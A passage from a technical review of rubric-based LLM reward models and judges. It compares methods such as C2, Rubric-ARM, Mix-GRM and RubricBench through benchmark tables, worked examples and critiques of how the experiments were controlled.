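Liu, Xu and colleagues include two Rubric-RM judgments of the same pair of responses about carbon capture as an investment. In one, Rubric-RM prefers response B because it is better organized and cites a more recent source. In the other, it prefers response B because response A never states clearly whether the investment is significant. Both judgments match the label and would pass a consistency filter, but they give different decisive reasons.

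CDRRM's main example has a similar problem. A user asks for an executive summary of a company, and the rejected response is long, heavily formatted and cut off mid-sentence. The generated rules forbid truncation and unrequested headings, so the judge rejects that response. The rules are sensible, but RM-Bench builds its pairs from correct and incorrect responses, so the label probably reflects an error in the content. A long, truncated version of the correct answer would break the same rules.

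The filter also changes which preferences the generator learns from, because it removes pairs where the judge's choice differs from the label even with the rubric. Some of those labels are mistakes, but others may reflect tastes that the judge's choices don't, such as a liking for B's warmth. In OpenRubrics, some of the labels come from GPT-4's ratings and Gemini does the filtering, so the two language models agree on many of the remaining pairs.

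Liu, Yang and colleagues don't report a version of CDRRM without the filter either, so how much it improves accuracy is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026), which describes rubrics for individual users' tastes in Amazon reviews. It uses a different filter, which removes criteria that are unstable or specific to one task. Without that filter, the margin by which the rubrics favored a user's real review over strong alternatives fell from 0.026 to 0.011.

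## C2 and Rubric-ARM: criteria trained by their effect on the verdict

The consistency filters in OpenRubrics and CDRRM can keep rubrics that did not influence the verdict. Two methods from 2026 train the rubric generator on how its rubrics affect the verdict. C2 (April) measures how far each rubric moves a judge towards or away from the label, and trains the judge to reject misleading rubrics. Rubric-ARM (February) rewards the generator whenever a judge using its rubric is right.

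### How far a rubric can move a judge

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) first tested whether models judge better with rubrics they write themselves. They used GRPO to train two judges on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, one from Tulu3-8B-SFT and one from Qwen3-8B. Both judges reason in free text before giving a verdict. The untrained versions of both models wrote the rubrics, each with a short analysis followed by a checklist. They tested the judges on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench.

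Most rubrics barely changed the probability the judge assigned to the correct response. To find out whether the judges were using the rubrics at all, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled five rubrics for each pair and had GPT-5 rate them from 1 to 5. They then selected 300 pairs with at least one good rubric (rated 4 or 5) and one poor one (rated 1 or 2).

| Accuracy on the 300 pairs (%) | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
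| --- | --- | --- |
| No rubric | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Random rubric | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Good rubric | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Poor rubric | 39.6 | 49.3 |

A random rubric made no difference to accuracy beyond sampling error, but good rubrics raised it substantially and poor ones lowered it substantially. So the judges follow rubrics, and the average effect is small because the good and poor ones roughly cancel out.

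The ratings are partly circular, however. GPT-5 read both responses and rated each rubric on how well it separated the chosen one from the rejected one. Kawabata and Sugawara's published rating prompt calls the responses A and B and doesn't include the label, but it reserves the lowest score for rubrics that would lead to a wrong judgment. GPT-5 therefore had to work out which response was better, and a "good" rubric is to some extent one that leads to the right judgment. The experiment shows how much the choice of rubric matters, but not that anyone could pick out the good ones without first judging the responses.

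### Helpful and misleading rubrics

C2 labels rubrics without GPT-5, using only the preference label and the base model's own probabilities. The base model first judges the pair without a rubric, which gives a margin:

m₀ = log P(correct verdict) − log P(wrong verdict)

The margin is positive if the model favors the correct response. The model then writes 16 rubrics and judges the pair again with each one. The margin with rubric r is

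m(r) = log P(correct verdict | r) − log P(wrong verdict | r)

and C2 sorts the rubrics by two rules:

- r is helpful if m(r) > max(0, m₀)
- r is misleading if m(r) < min(0, m₀)

Suppose the base model, without a rubric, gives the correct pasta response A a probability of only 0.4, because B is friendlier and more specific. The margin m₀ is log(0.4 / 0.6), or −0.41. One rubric tests whether the response correctly states how altitude affects boiling, and raises the probability of A to 0.7. The margin becomes log(0.7 / 0.3), or +0.85, which is above zero, so the rubric is helpful. Another tests whether the response gives a definite number of minutes, and lowers the probability of A to 0.2. The margin becomes −1.39, which is below −0.41, so the rubric is misleading. A third rubric that raised the probability to 0.45 would be neither, because the verdict would still be wrong.

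If the model had given A a probability of 0.7 from the start, a helpful rubric would have to raise it above 0.7. An empty rubric that left the probability unchanged would therefore fail, even though it would pass an ordinary consistency filter.

For each pair, C2 keeps the helpful rubric with the highest margin and the misleading one with the lowest. If the 16 sampled rubrics don't include both kinds, the model samples again, up to five more times. Kawabata and Sugawara obtained both kinds for 98% of the 5,000 training pairs with Tulu3 and for 93% with Qwen3. So for nearly every pair, the untrained model could write both a rubric that led it to the right verdict and one that led it to the wrong verdict.

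### Training the generator to help and the judge to refuse

DPO trains the generator on these rubrics, with the helpful rubric as the preferred output and the misleading one as the rejected output. The generator's input includes the question and both responses, but not the label.

The judge trains with GRPO on two kinds of task. In one, it judges the pair without a rubric. In the other, it receives a helpful or a misleading rubric, writes an analysis, labels the rubric "helpful" or "misleading", and gives its verdict. The reward for the second task is a weighted sum of three parts, each worth +1 or −1: the verdict (weight 0.6), the assessment of the rubric (0.3) and the output format (0.1). In the pasta example, a judge that called the rubric about definite minutes misleading and chose A would earn 1.0. One that called it helpful but chose A would earn 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and one that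 called it helpful and chose B would earn −0.8.

In use, the generator writes one rubric. If the judge declares it helpful, its verdict stands. Otherwise the judge starts again without a rubric.

The judge can't always recognize a misleading rubric without some idea of which response is better, and it can make mistakes even with a sound rubric. In one published example, two C++ functions are meant to return a list of n numbers, but the first contains a loop that never ends. The rubric's criterion is whether the loop runs exactly n times. The judge accepted the rubric and correctly described one loop as endless and the other as sound, but it mixed up which response contained which and chose the faulty function.

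### A free-form judge trained on the same preferences

Kawabata and Sugawara compared C2 with the free-form judges from their first experiments. Both started from the same models and learned from the same 5,000 preference pairs. C2 has about three times as many training examples because each pair also appears with a helpful rubric and with a misleading one. The free-form judges therefore trained for three passes over their data, and C2 for one. Kawabata and Sugawara also gave the free-form judges rubrics from the untrained base model (self-written) or from Qwen3-32B. The scores are averages over three training runs.

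| Accuracy (%) | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Tulu3-8B**, untrained | 67.2 | 56.1 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 45.3 |
| Free-form judge | 73.7 | 64.9 | 45.6 | 35.8 | 55.0 |
| with self-written rubrics | 70.8 | 64.2 | 40.8 | 35.2 | 52.8 |
| with Qwen3-32B's rubrics | 84.9 | 77.7 | 59.6 | 59.2 | 70.4 |
| C2 | 77.2 | 65.6 | 50.7 | 39.8 | 58.3 |
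| **Qwen3-8B**, untrained | 89.1 | 80.1 | 69.7 | 60.9 | 75.0 |
| Free-form judge | 89.8 | 81.3 | 67.6 | 60.1 | 74.7 |
| with self-written rubrics | 90.8 | 81.3 | 69.4 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| with Qwen3-32B's rubrics | 91.3 | 84.6 | 73.9 | 63.9 | 78.4 |
| C2 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 71.0 | 63.5 | 78.5 |

C2 beat the free-form judge by 3.3 points with Tulu3 and by 3.8 with Qwen3. This result is better controlled than those for OpenRubrics and CDRRM. C2 also trained without rubrics from a stronger model, so the gain can't come from a teacher's knowledge.

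The free-form judge's prompt also tells it to state its evaluation criteria before comparing the responses. The experiment therefore compares criteria that a judge writes for itself with criteria that come from a separate, trained generator and that the judge may reject, so it still doesn't quite test free text against criteria. The Qwen3 baseline is also weak, because training the free-form judge left it slightly worse on average than the untrained model, but C2 beat the untrained model too, by 3.5 points.

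Rubrics from Qwen3-32B added 3.7 points for Qwen3-8B, which C2 matched, and 15.4 points for Tulu3, far more than C2 added. On JudgeBench's difficult questions, they raised Tulu3 from 35.8% to 59.2%. Qwen3-32B, which also read both responses, had probably worked out the better answer and put it into the rubric, since advice to check for accuracy wouldn't enable a weak model to solve such questions. Kawabata and Sugawara treat these rubrics as an upper bound, but RubricBench found that models' rubrics are still worse than those written by people.

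### Which half of C2 does the work

Kawabata and Sugawara also tested each half of C2 without the other. The table combines their ablation with the main results, averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

| Judge | Rubrics | Tulu3-8B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free-form | None | 61.4 | 79.6 |
| Free-form | Untrained generator | 58.6 | 80.5 |
| Free-form | C2's generator | 62.7 | 81.2 |
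| C2's judge | Untrained generator | 63.3 | 82.0 |
| C2's judge | C2's generator | 64.5 | 83.5 |
| Trained without misleading rubrics | Trained without misleading rubrics | 60.9 | 80.7 |

Training the generator helped Tulu3's free-form judge the most, turning a loss of 2.8 points into a gain of 1.3. But for both base models, C2's judge did better with untrained rubrics than the free-form judge did with trained ones. Kawabata and Sugawara conclude that trusting rubrics selectively matters more than writing better ones.

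That conclusion depends on a comparison with C2's judge given no rubric, which Kawabata and Sugawara don't report. Training could have made it a better judge in general, since it practised on each pair with both a helpful and a misleading rubric. On the 300 hard pairs, they raised the share of deliberately bad rubrics from 10% to 90%. The free-form Qwen3 judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%. Rejecting the bad rubrics doesn't fully explain the 70%, because the free-form judge scored only 61.0% on the same pairs with no rubric. C2's judge was therefore probably better even without a rubric.

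C2 did less well with Tulu3, falling from 51% to 46%, while the free-form judge fell from 53% to 39%. Even when 90% of the rubrics were good, C2 did no better than the free-form judge had done without rubrics, perhaps because the weaker model rejected many useful ones.

The last row of the table shows how much C2 depends on misleading rubrics. When Kawabata and Sugawara left them out, Tulu3 did worse than the plain free-form judge. However, they also trained the generator in this variant by supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO, so two things changed at once. Con-J also depended on its negative examples.

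The trained generator's rubrics are also better by other measures. The average rating GPT-5 gave them rose from 2.11 to 2.66 for Tulu3 and from 3.15 to 3.52 for Qwen3. Kawabata and Sugawara checked 160 of Qwen3's rubrics themselves, without knowing which generator had written them. The share with no errors rose from 35% to 52.5%, mostly because vague rubrics, such as ones that only require a response to be accurate, fell from 34% to 5%. But the share with demands the user hadn't made rose from 12.5% to 19%. Training a generator to separate two responses can reward such demands, because they can separate the responses as well as real ones.

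### More computing time, and policies trained on the verdicts

C2 generates about two and a half times as much text per comparison as the free-form judge, so its advantage could have come from the extra computation. To test this, Kawabata and Sugawara gave the free-form judge 2.5 times as many runs as C2, which had 4, 8, 16 or 32, and took the majority verdict. C2 stayed two to three points ahead on RewardBench with Tulu3 and about two points ahead with Qwen3. They ran this test only on RewardBench, where C2's original lead with Qwen3 was smallest.

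The better verdicts also produced better policies. Each base model wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, C2 or the free-form judge chose preference pairs through a tournament, and the base model trained on those pairs with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Tulu3's length-adjusted win rate rose from 12.8% to 19.0% with the free-form judge and to 25.0% with C2. Qwen3's rose from 37.4% to 38.2% and 40.9%, respectively. GPT-4o decides the wins on AlpacaEval, so these figures measure one language model's preferences. But C2 was also better at picking the best of 16 solutions by Qwen3-8B to mathematics problems with known answers. It chose correctly 92.6% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the free-form judge.

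### Rubric-ARM: generator and judge take turns

C2 measures the effect of rubrics once, on an untrained judge, whereas Rubric-ARM's generator and judge keep adapting to each other during training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which builds on OpenRubrics and comes largely from the same researchers. Both models start from Qwen3-8B and are first fine-tuned with supervision on OpenRubrics-style data, so Rubric-ARM, unlike C2, learns something from larger models. Training then alternates between the two models for three rounds, each on new data.

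The generator stays fixed during the judge's training phase. It writes one rubric for each prompt, and the judge uses it to write seven judgments. Each judgment can earn one reward for the correct verdict and another for the right format, which requires the judge to address every criterion, justify its decision and then name a winner.

The judge stays fixed while the generator trains. The generator writes six rubrics for a prompt, and the judge gives one verdict using each. A rubric gets a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then reinforces the rubrics that score above the average of the six.

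A rubric in Rubric-ARM therefore has to do better than the generator's other rubrics, which is a stricter requirement than agreement with the label. But Rubric-ARM's rewards don't compare using a rubric with using none, as C2's margins do. This may be why other researchers later found that Rubric-ARM's judge was more accurate without its rubrics.

The February version of the Rubric-ARM paper compares the alternating training to expectation-maximization, a method for fitting models with an unobserved variable, which here is the rubric. The analogy is loose because expectation-maximization would infer the rubric from everything known about the pair, including the label, while Rubric-ARM's generator is given only the prompt. Xu and colleagues left the comparison out of the version they published at ICML 2026.

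### Why not train both at once?

If both models changed together, each would have to learn while the other was changing. A rubric that led the judge to the right verdict before an update might lead it to the wrong one afterwards, so the generator would get contradictory rewards for the same text. Xu and colleagues support their schedule with an argument about noise in the gradient, which is the direction in which an update changes the model. They measure this noise as the gradient's variance.

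Let p(r) be the probability that the judge is right with rubric r. Let u_j be the gradient of the log-probability of the judge's correct verdict, and u_r that of the rubric's log-probability. With a fixed rubric, the variance of the judge's update is

p(1 − p) ‖u_j‖²

For the generator, which samples new rubrics all the time, it is

E[p(r)(1 − p(r)) ‖u_r‖²] + Var(p(r) u_r)

The first term comes from the judge's uncertain verdicts, and the second from differences between rubrics. Suppose that p is 0.7 for every rubric and that both gradients have length 1. The judge's variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The generator's first term is also 0.21, and its second is 0.7² = 0.49, because the vectors u_r average to zero over the rubrics it might write. Its total is 0.70, more than three times the judge's, even though all rubrics in this example are equally good and it has nothing to learn. Xu and colleagues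 prove that the generator's variance is higher whenever its gradient isn't too much shorter than the judge's, and conclude that the judge should be trained first, with the rubrics held fixed.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward to reduce this noise, but the derivation leaves that step out. Subtracting 0.7 from each reward lowers the generator's variance in the example to 0.21. The argument also concerns which model should train first, not whether they should take turns. Xu and colleagues report no run in which both models update together, so the claim that this would be unstable is plausible but untested.

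They did test the order and the format reward. The table gives the average over the same ten sets of comparisons used for Rubric-RM, the OpenRubrics model, and shows RewardBench 2's precise-instructions category separately.

| Accuracy (%) | All ten sets | Precise instructions | Precise instructions, five votes | Other nine sets | HelpSteer3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubric-RM | 70.1 | 34.4 | 40.0 | 74.1 | 67.0 |
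| Rubric-ARM | 74.8 | 41.9 | 46.2 | 78.4 | 69.8 |
| Generator first | 72.4 | 24.4 | 39.4 | 77.6 | 71.8 |
| No format reward | 72.6 | 25.6 | 43.8 | 77.8 | 70.8 |

Training the generator first lowered the score by 2.4 points, and dropping the format reward lowered it by 2.2. Both losses came mostly from the precise-instructions category, and much of the loss there disappeared when the judge voted five times. On the other nine sets, the differences were 0.8 and 0.6 points. On HelpSteer3's human labels, both altered versions did better than the full method. The order of training therefore seems to matter for checking explicit constraints, but there is little sign that it matters for predicting people's choices.

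The evidence for reinforcement learning as a whole is stronger, since Rubric-ARM beats Rubric-RM by 4.7 points and the gain extends across all ten sets. It's unclear how much of this gain comes from the rubrics, because Xu and colleagues didn't train a free-form judge with reinforcement learning on the same pairs, although reinforcement learning had produced most of RM-R1's gain on RewardBench. Their example from IFBench, a test of instruction following, suggests that the judge improved at least as much as the criteria did. In it, a user asks for exactly two paragraphs containing the words "cloud storage" and "open-source". Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM both listed these requirements as hard rules, but Rubric-RM's judge miscounted the paragraphs and chose the response that lacked "open-source".

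Rubric-ARM's judge is also less sensitive to the order of the responses. Across six test sets, reordering them changed its accuracy by 1.3 points on average, compared with 2.5 for Rubric-RM and 4.6 for a 7B RM-R1. Xu and colleagues attribute this to shuffling the responses during training. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rewards from Rubric-ARM raised its average score on tests of instruction following and chat from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 using RM-R1.

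### Criteria written with and without the responses

C2's generator reads both responses before it writes, so its rubrics can contain much of the verdict. The rubric for a question about making bubble solution included the statement "Assistant B excels in Completeness and Helpfulness" in its analysis. Its checklist included a question about whether the response avoids misleading ingredients such as vinegar, which only the other response had recommended. For a problem about the smallest possible sum of two numbers, the checklist included a question about whether the response gives 72 or an incorrect value such as 120, which were the two responses' answers. DPO encourages this because naming the winner is an effective way to raise the judge's margin. C2 therefore works more like two judges conferring than like one judge applying a list of standards. Kawabata and Sugawara don't report how the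 judge performs with the checklist alone.

Rubric-ARM's generator can't leak a verdict in this way, because it receives only the prompt. The prompt is enough when it contains the decisive requirement. For example, one RewardBench question opens with a definition of war and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. Rubric-ARM's first rule was that the response must address thumb wars directly, and its judge rejected a response about armed conflict that another trained judge had preferred. On the pasta question, the judge would have to find the physics error without help from the rubric, as with OpenRubrics. But the same rubric could be used for every new response that a policy generates during training.

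The published scores don't show which design predicts preferences better. Both methods use Qwen3-8B, but their training pairs differ. Kawabata and Sugawara also report scores on whole benchmarks, while Xu and colleagues report scores on selected categories and on several instruction-following tests on which C2 wasn't evaluated. A direct test would train C2's generator twice on the same pairs, once with the responses in its input and once without them.

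## Mix-GRM: the same rationales rearranged for breadth or depth

C2 and Rubric-ARM each add a second model to the judge. Mix-GRM, from March 2026, uses a single judge and changes how it arranges its rationale. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four judges from Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model without chat training. One learned ordinary free-form rationales. Another learned to compare the responses on many principles (breadth), and a third learned to solve the task first and then apply only a few principles (depth). The fourth, Mix-GRM, learned breadth for preference tasks and depth for tasks with a correct answer.

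Each judge trained on 9,000 examples in supervised fine-tuning and 21,000 in reinforcement learning, where the reward depends only on the verdict. Nearly half of the preference pairs come from HelpSteer3, which human annotators labelled. The rest cover code, mathematics, safety and instruction following.

### Cutting rationales into units

DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, wrote the raw rationales from a standard judging prompt that doesn't include the preference label. It then split each rationale into units. Each unit has a principle (a general rule about good responses), a judgment of the two responses under that rule, and a sub-verdict on which is better.

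Suppose DeepSeek-V3 wrote two rationales about the pasta pair. The units might be:

| Rationale | Principle | Judgment | Sub-verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Advice must rest on correct facts | B "has the physics backwards" | A |
| 1 | A response should be friendly | "B is friendlier" | B |
| 2 | Explanations must be accurate | B's claim about boiling is false | A |
| 2 | A response should be concise | A answers in two sentences | A |
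| 2 | Instructions should be specific | B gives a number of minutes | B |

To build a breadth rationale, DeepSeek-V3 merges the units from both samples. Units with similar principles become one, and the majority of their sub-verdicts decides the merged sub-verdict. The merging prompt restricts the model to material from the original rationales:

> Accuracy: A gives the right reason for a longer cooking time, while B has the physics backwards. Better: A
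>
> Concision: A answers in two sentences. Better: A
>
> Friendliness: B has the warmer tone. Better: B
>
> Specific instructions: B gives a number of minutes. Better: B
>
> Verdict: A

The units have no weights, so the judge still has to decide that accuracy matters more than friendliness.

For a depth rationale, DeepSeek-V3 answers the user's question itself. It then picks one principle if possible, and three at most, discards the old judgments and judges the responses again with its own answer as the reference:

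> Solution: Air pressure is lower at 2,500 metres, so water boils at about 92 °C. Pasta cooks more slowly in cooler water and needs extra time.
>
> Accuracy: A agrees with the solution. B is wrong about both the boiling point and the cooking time. Better: A
>
> Verdict: A

Both structures lead to the right verdict here, but they can lead to different verdicts on an arithmetic task. Suppose a shop cuts the price of a £40 coat by 25% and later raises it by 25%. Response A says only that the coat now costs £37.50. Response B argues under two neat headings that the changes cancel out, so the price is £40 again.

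A breadth judge might credit B for its structure and explanation, credit A for brevity, and choose B. Even if it listed accuracy as a principle, it might accept B's argument, because the format doesn't require it to calculate the price. A depth judge calculates 40 × 0.75 = 30 and 30 × 1.25 = 37.50, then chooses A. But if its solution contained the cancellation mistake, it would choose B, because the depth prompt requires it to treat its solution as correct.

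RM-R1 makes a similar split by stating in its output whether a question is chat or reasoning, whereas Mix-GRM learns the split from examples.

### Accuracy after each stage

Zhang and colleagues sorted the categories of five benchmarks (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, RMB and PPE) into preference tasks and correctness tasks, but left safety out of this split.

| Accuracy (%) | Preference, fine-tuned | Correctness, fine-tuned | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
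| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unstructured | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Matched mixture | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that breadth suits preference tasks and depth suits correctness tasks. Their results after fine-tuning support this, though mostly because each structure does badly on the other's tasks. Compared with unstructured rationales, breadth scored 1.1 points higher on preference and 2.0 lower on correctness, while depth scored 0.6 higher on correctness and 2.3 lower on preference.

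After reinforcement learning, only half of the claim holds. Depth caught up with breadth on preference tasks and was 6.2 points ahead on correctness, so a developer who could use only one structure would have no reason to choose breadth. Depth's lead averaged 12.4 points over the four mathematics categories and 3.2 over the other seven, which cover code, factual accuracy and specialist knowledge.

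The mixture was best on both kinds of task, but its lead on preference is fragile. It beat depth by 1.6 points, and 1.1 of those come from the precise-instructions category of RewardBench 2, where it got 60 of 160 prompts right and depth got 42. Its lead over breadth depends on giving each benchmark equal weight, as the table does. If each category counts equally instead, the two tie on preference at 66.4% after fine-tuning.

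### What counts as a preference task

Several of the seven preference categories have labels that can be checked. The precise-instructions category and IFEval both use programs to check responses. *Beyond Length Scaling* counts IFEval as preference, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* lists it among PPE's correctness tests. The chat category of RM-Bench tests factual accuracy. To build it, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a good response and then insert factual errors into it. After human annotators confirmed that the original was correct and the altered version wrong, 183 questions remained.

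These are the scores by category after reinforcement learning:

| Accuracy (%) | Unstructured | Breadth | Depth | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench, chat | 83.0 | 86.2 | 85.3 | 86.2 |
| RewardBench 2, focus | 86.7 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 91.3 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 29.4 | 28.8 | 26.3 | 37.5 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 68.5 | 70.1 | 75.6 | 72.7 |
| RMB, helpfulness | 73.8 | 79.2 | 75.4 | 78.1 |
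| PPE, human votes | 65.8 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 65.9 |
| PPE, IFEval | 57.1 | 55.3 | 56.4 | 57.4 |

Depth does best relative to breadth on RM-Bench's chat pairs, which would be expected if those pairs really test correctness. The results support the original claim somewhat better when the three checkable categories are left out. On the remaining four, breadth leads depth by 6.0 points after fine-tuning and 1.1 after reinforcement learning.

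But nearly all of that 1.1-point lead comes from RMB, whose labels come from GPT-4. On PPE's human votes, the four judges are within 0.2 points of each other. After fine-tuning alone, the unstructured judge did best on these votes with 64.3%, followed by breadth with 63.5%, depth with 63.1% and the mixture with 62.0%. Rearranging the rationales did not noticeably improve predictions of ordinary users' choices at either stage. Breadth may help a judge predict GPT-4's ratings but not people's votes.

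### Length, sampling and the teacher's solutions

Longer text or more sampling could produce differences like these, so Zhang and colleagues compared how much reasoning each type of rationale requires. A breadth rationale needs two sampled rationales, and a depth rationale needs one solution and one judgment, so each takes about two passes of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues don't count the merging step as a pass because it adds no new information.

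| Average tokens | Fine-tuning example | Judgment during reinforcement learning | Judgment at test time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth | 711 | 830 | 824 |
| Depth | 624 | 682 | 702 |
| Matched mixture | 648 | 725 | 731 |

The match is close but not exact. Breadth judgments were 17% longer at test time, so length can't explain why depth did better on correctness. This comparison doesn't include the unstructured judge, whose training rationales appear to need only one pass, so the gains over it could come partly from the extra computation used to prepare the breadth and depth data.

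Depth has another advantage that has little to do with structure, because its training texts contain DeepSeek-V3's solutions and the student can learn mathematics from them. The breadth texts contain only comparisons of finished responses. A control that added the same solutions to unstructured rationales would separate the benefit of the solutions from the benefit of judging fewer principles.

The results for breadth also depend on how DeepSeek-V3 merges the units. The main experiment merged two rationales. In an ablation, Zhang and colleagues merged up to four, and accuracy rose with the number. The best version kept only the ten principles that appeared most often across the four rationales, and scored 71.8% on preference and 72.7% on correctness. If these figures are comparable with the main results, this version did slightly better than unstructured rationales even on correctness, where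 they scored 72.2%. Breadth's weakness on correctness in the main experiment may therefore come partly from rarely mentioned principles that add noise.

The experiments also test whether it helps to keep only rationales whose verdicts match the recorded label, which the OpenRubrics and CDRRM papers do not. The verdicts matched for 87.1% of the raw rationales, 90.2% of the merged breadth versions and 88.5% of the depth versions. Training on 9,000 rationales with matching verdicts gave 70.1% accuracy, against 69.8% for 9,000 unfiltered ones. Zhang and colleagues used the unfiltered data and write in one place that it works better, though in their figures it does slightly worse.

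So the filter made little difference here. DeepSeek-V3 was right on almost nine pairs in ten, which left few wrong verdicts to remove, and the filter might matter more for harder pairs. The result is about a judge's own rationales, so it may not carry over to the rubrics that OpenRubrics and CDRRM filter.

### Why the judge switches structure

Mix-GRM's fine-tuning data always paired preference tasks with breadth and correctness tasks with depth. The judge used the intended structure on 73% of test items after fine-tuning and on 95% after reinforcement learning, although the reward did not depend on structure. Zhang and colleagues identified the structure by counting principles and looking for characteristic phrases, such as a statement that the judge will solve the task first.

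A reward for correct verdicts can indirectly change which structure the judge uses. Suppose the judge writes eight judgments of a mathematics pair. Six use depth, and five of those are correct. Two use breadth, and one of those is correct. GRPO gives each correct judgment a value of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The values add up to +1.15 for depth and −1.15 for breadth, so depth becomes more likely on similar tasks. If both structures were equally accurate, neither would gain on average.

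The rise to 95% is therefore evidence that the matched structure gave this judge more correct verdicts. Zhang and colleagues go further and call the specialization an "inherent structural necessity" that the model discovered. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning had trained the judge to use depth only on correctness tasks and breadth only on preference tasks, so it would probably do worse with an unfamiliar combination whichever structure suited the task better. A stronger test would start with a judge fine-tuned to use both structures on every kind of task. If reinforcement learning still led it to use depth for correctness and breadth for preference, the fine-tuning couldn't be the reason.

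Two published examples illustrate the failures that Zhang and colleagues describe. In one, a user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan. The depth judge preferred a detailed answer in English, while the breadth judge included language among its principles and chose the answer in Japanese. In the other, a user asks which chemical reaction is most likely to occur. The breadth judge chose a wrong answer that discussed more of the options, while the depth judge worked out the reaction and chose the correct answer.

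Although the mixture succeeded, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, found that training a judge in one domain can reduce its accuracy in another. They trained a 7B judge on mathematics, code and safety. Its accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics rose from 86.6% to 96.4% with mathematics data, but fell to 92.6% when they added code and safety. Accuracy on safety fell by three points when they added mathematics, then recovered with safety data. Part of their explanation is that updates for one domain can undo what the judge learned from another.

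They got better results by training a separate specialist for each domain and using its word-by-word probabilities to correct a shared student's judgments. Across eight benchmarks and two base models, this raised the average score by 4.6 to 5.55% relative to ordinary mixed training. This is consistent with Mix-GRM's results, because all four of Zhang and colleagues' judges trained on mixed domains. The mixture beat judges restricted to one structure, but Zhang and colleagues didn't compare it with a judge specialized in mathematics or chat.

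### Beside a scalar model

Zhang and colleagues also ran published reward models on the five benchmarks. The averages for these models cover the full benchmarks rather than only the preference and correctness categories.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-GRM 16B | 65.2 |
| RM-R1 7B, from Qwen2.5 | 70.1 |
| Unstructured judge, fine-tuned | 73.3 |
| Rubric-RM 8B | 74.7 |
| Mix-GRM, fine-tuned | 75.1 |
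| FARE-8B | 75.9 |
| Skywork, scalar | 76.5 |
| Unstructured judge, after reinforcement learning | 76.9 |
| Mix-GRM, after reinforcement learning | 79.4 |

The Skywork model beats RM-R1 by 6.4 points and Rubric-RM by 1.8. It also beats Mix-GRM before reinforcement learning, but the full Mix-GRM beats Skywork by 2.9 points. This comparison is more useful than the average lead of 8.2% over open reward models in the paper's abstract, because that average includes much weaker judges.

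None of these gaps isolates the effect of writing a rationale, because the models differ in their base models and training pairs. FARE-8B, another judge, was trained on about 2.5 million examples, and Zhang and colleagues' baseline table has no scalar model trained from Qwen3-8B-Base on Mix-GRM's data. Only the comparison between the unstructured judge and Mix-GRM is controlled. There, structure added 1.8 points after fine-tuning and 2.5 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added more than structure did, 3.6 points for the unstructured judge and 4.3 for Mix-GRM.

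The judges again compare differently when tested on human votes. Rubric-RM predicted 63.8% of PPE's votes and FARE-8B 63.4%, both slightly better than Mix-GRM before reinforcement learning. RM-R1 predicted only 57.1%, but the paper gives the same figure for another version of RM-R1, so one of the two may be a copying error.

When choosing among finished answers, Mix-GRM did best in mathematics. It picked a correct solution from ten candidates for 43.2% of the problems in the MATH test set, compared with 37.7% for RM-R1 and 35.2% for FARE-8B. The differences nearly disappeared when the judges labelled pairs for training a chat model with DPO. On two tests of instruction following, the resulting model's win rate averaged 12.1% with Mix-GRM and 12.0% with FARE-8B.

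## RubricBench: criteria written by people against criteria written by models

Language models wrote nearly all the criteria in the experiments so far, so the results can't show how much better a judge would do with good criteria from people. Researchers at City University of Hong Kong, Tencent and other institutions published the benchmark *RubricBench* in March 2026. It includes a rubric by human experts for every prompt. Judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with the experts' rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves.

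### Pairs that mislead judges

RubricBench contains 1,147 preference pairs selected from HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2 because they were difficult in at least one of three ways. In some, the prompt combines several requirements, including unstated ones. For example, an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon. In others, the rejected response looks better because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has neater formatting or sounds more confident. The pasta pair would qualify on length. In the third group, judge models made at least two kinds of reasoning error, such as inventing a step or missing a constraint.

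This selection helps explain why some judges score below the 50% expected from guessing. It also limits how far the results apply to ordinary pairs, because a judge that is already right on 90% of RewardBench pairs can't gain 27 points from better criteria.

### How the experts wrote their rubrics

The nine annotators were practitioners and doctoral candidates. Two of them independently wrote a rubric for each prompt without reading the responses. A rubric has 2 to 10 yes/no questions, each about a single requirement. Annotators could include requirements that the prompt only implies, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

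A senior reviewer then merged the two versions, keeping the criteria they agreed on and removing any that were subjective, ambiguous or inessential. A further check removed contradictions, overlaps and criteria with no basis in the prompt. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six questions.

Finally, the developers spot-checked the experts' rubrics for safety and reasoning tasks on other model responses to make sure the criteria separated good responses from bad ones. The generated rubrics had no such check, so the experts had a small advantage beyond their expertise.

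### The same judge with different criteria

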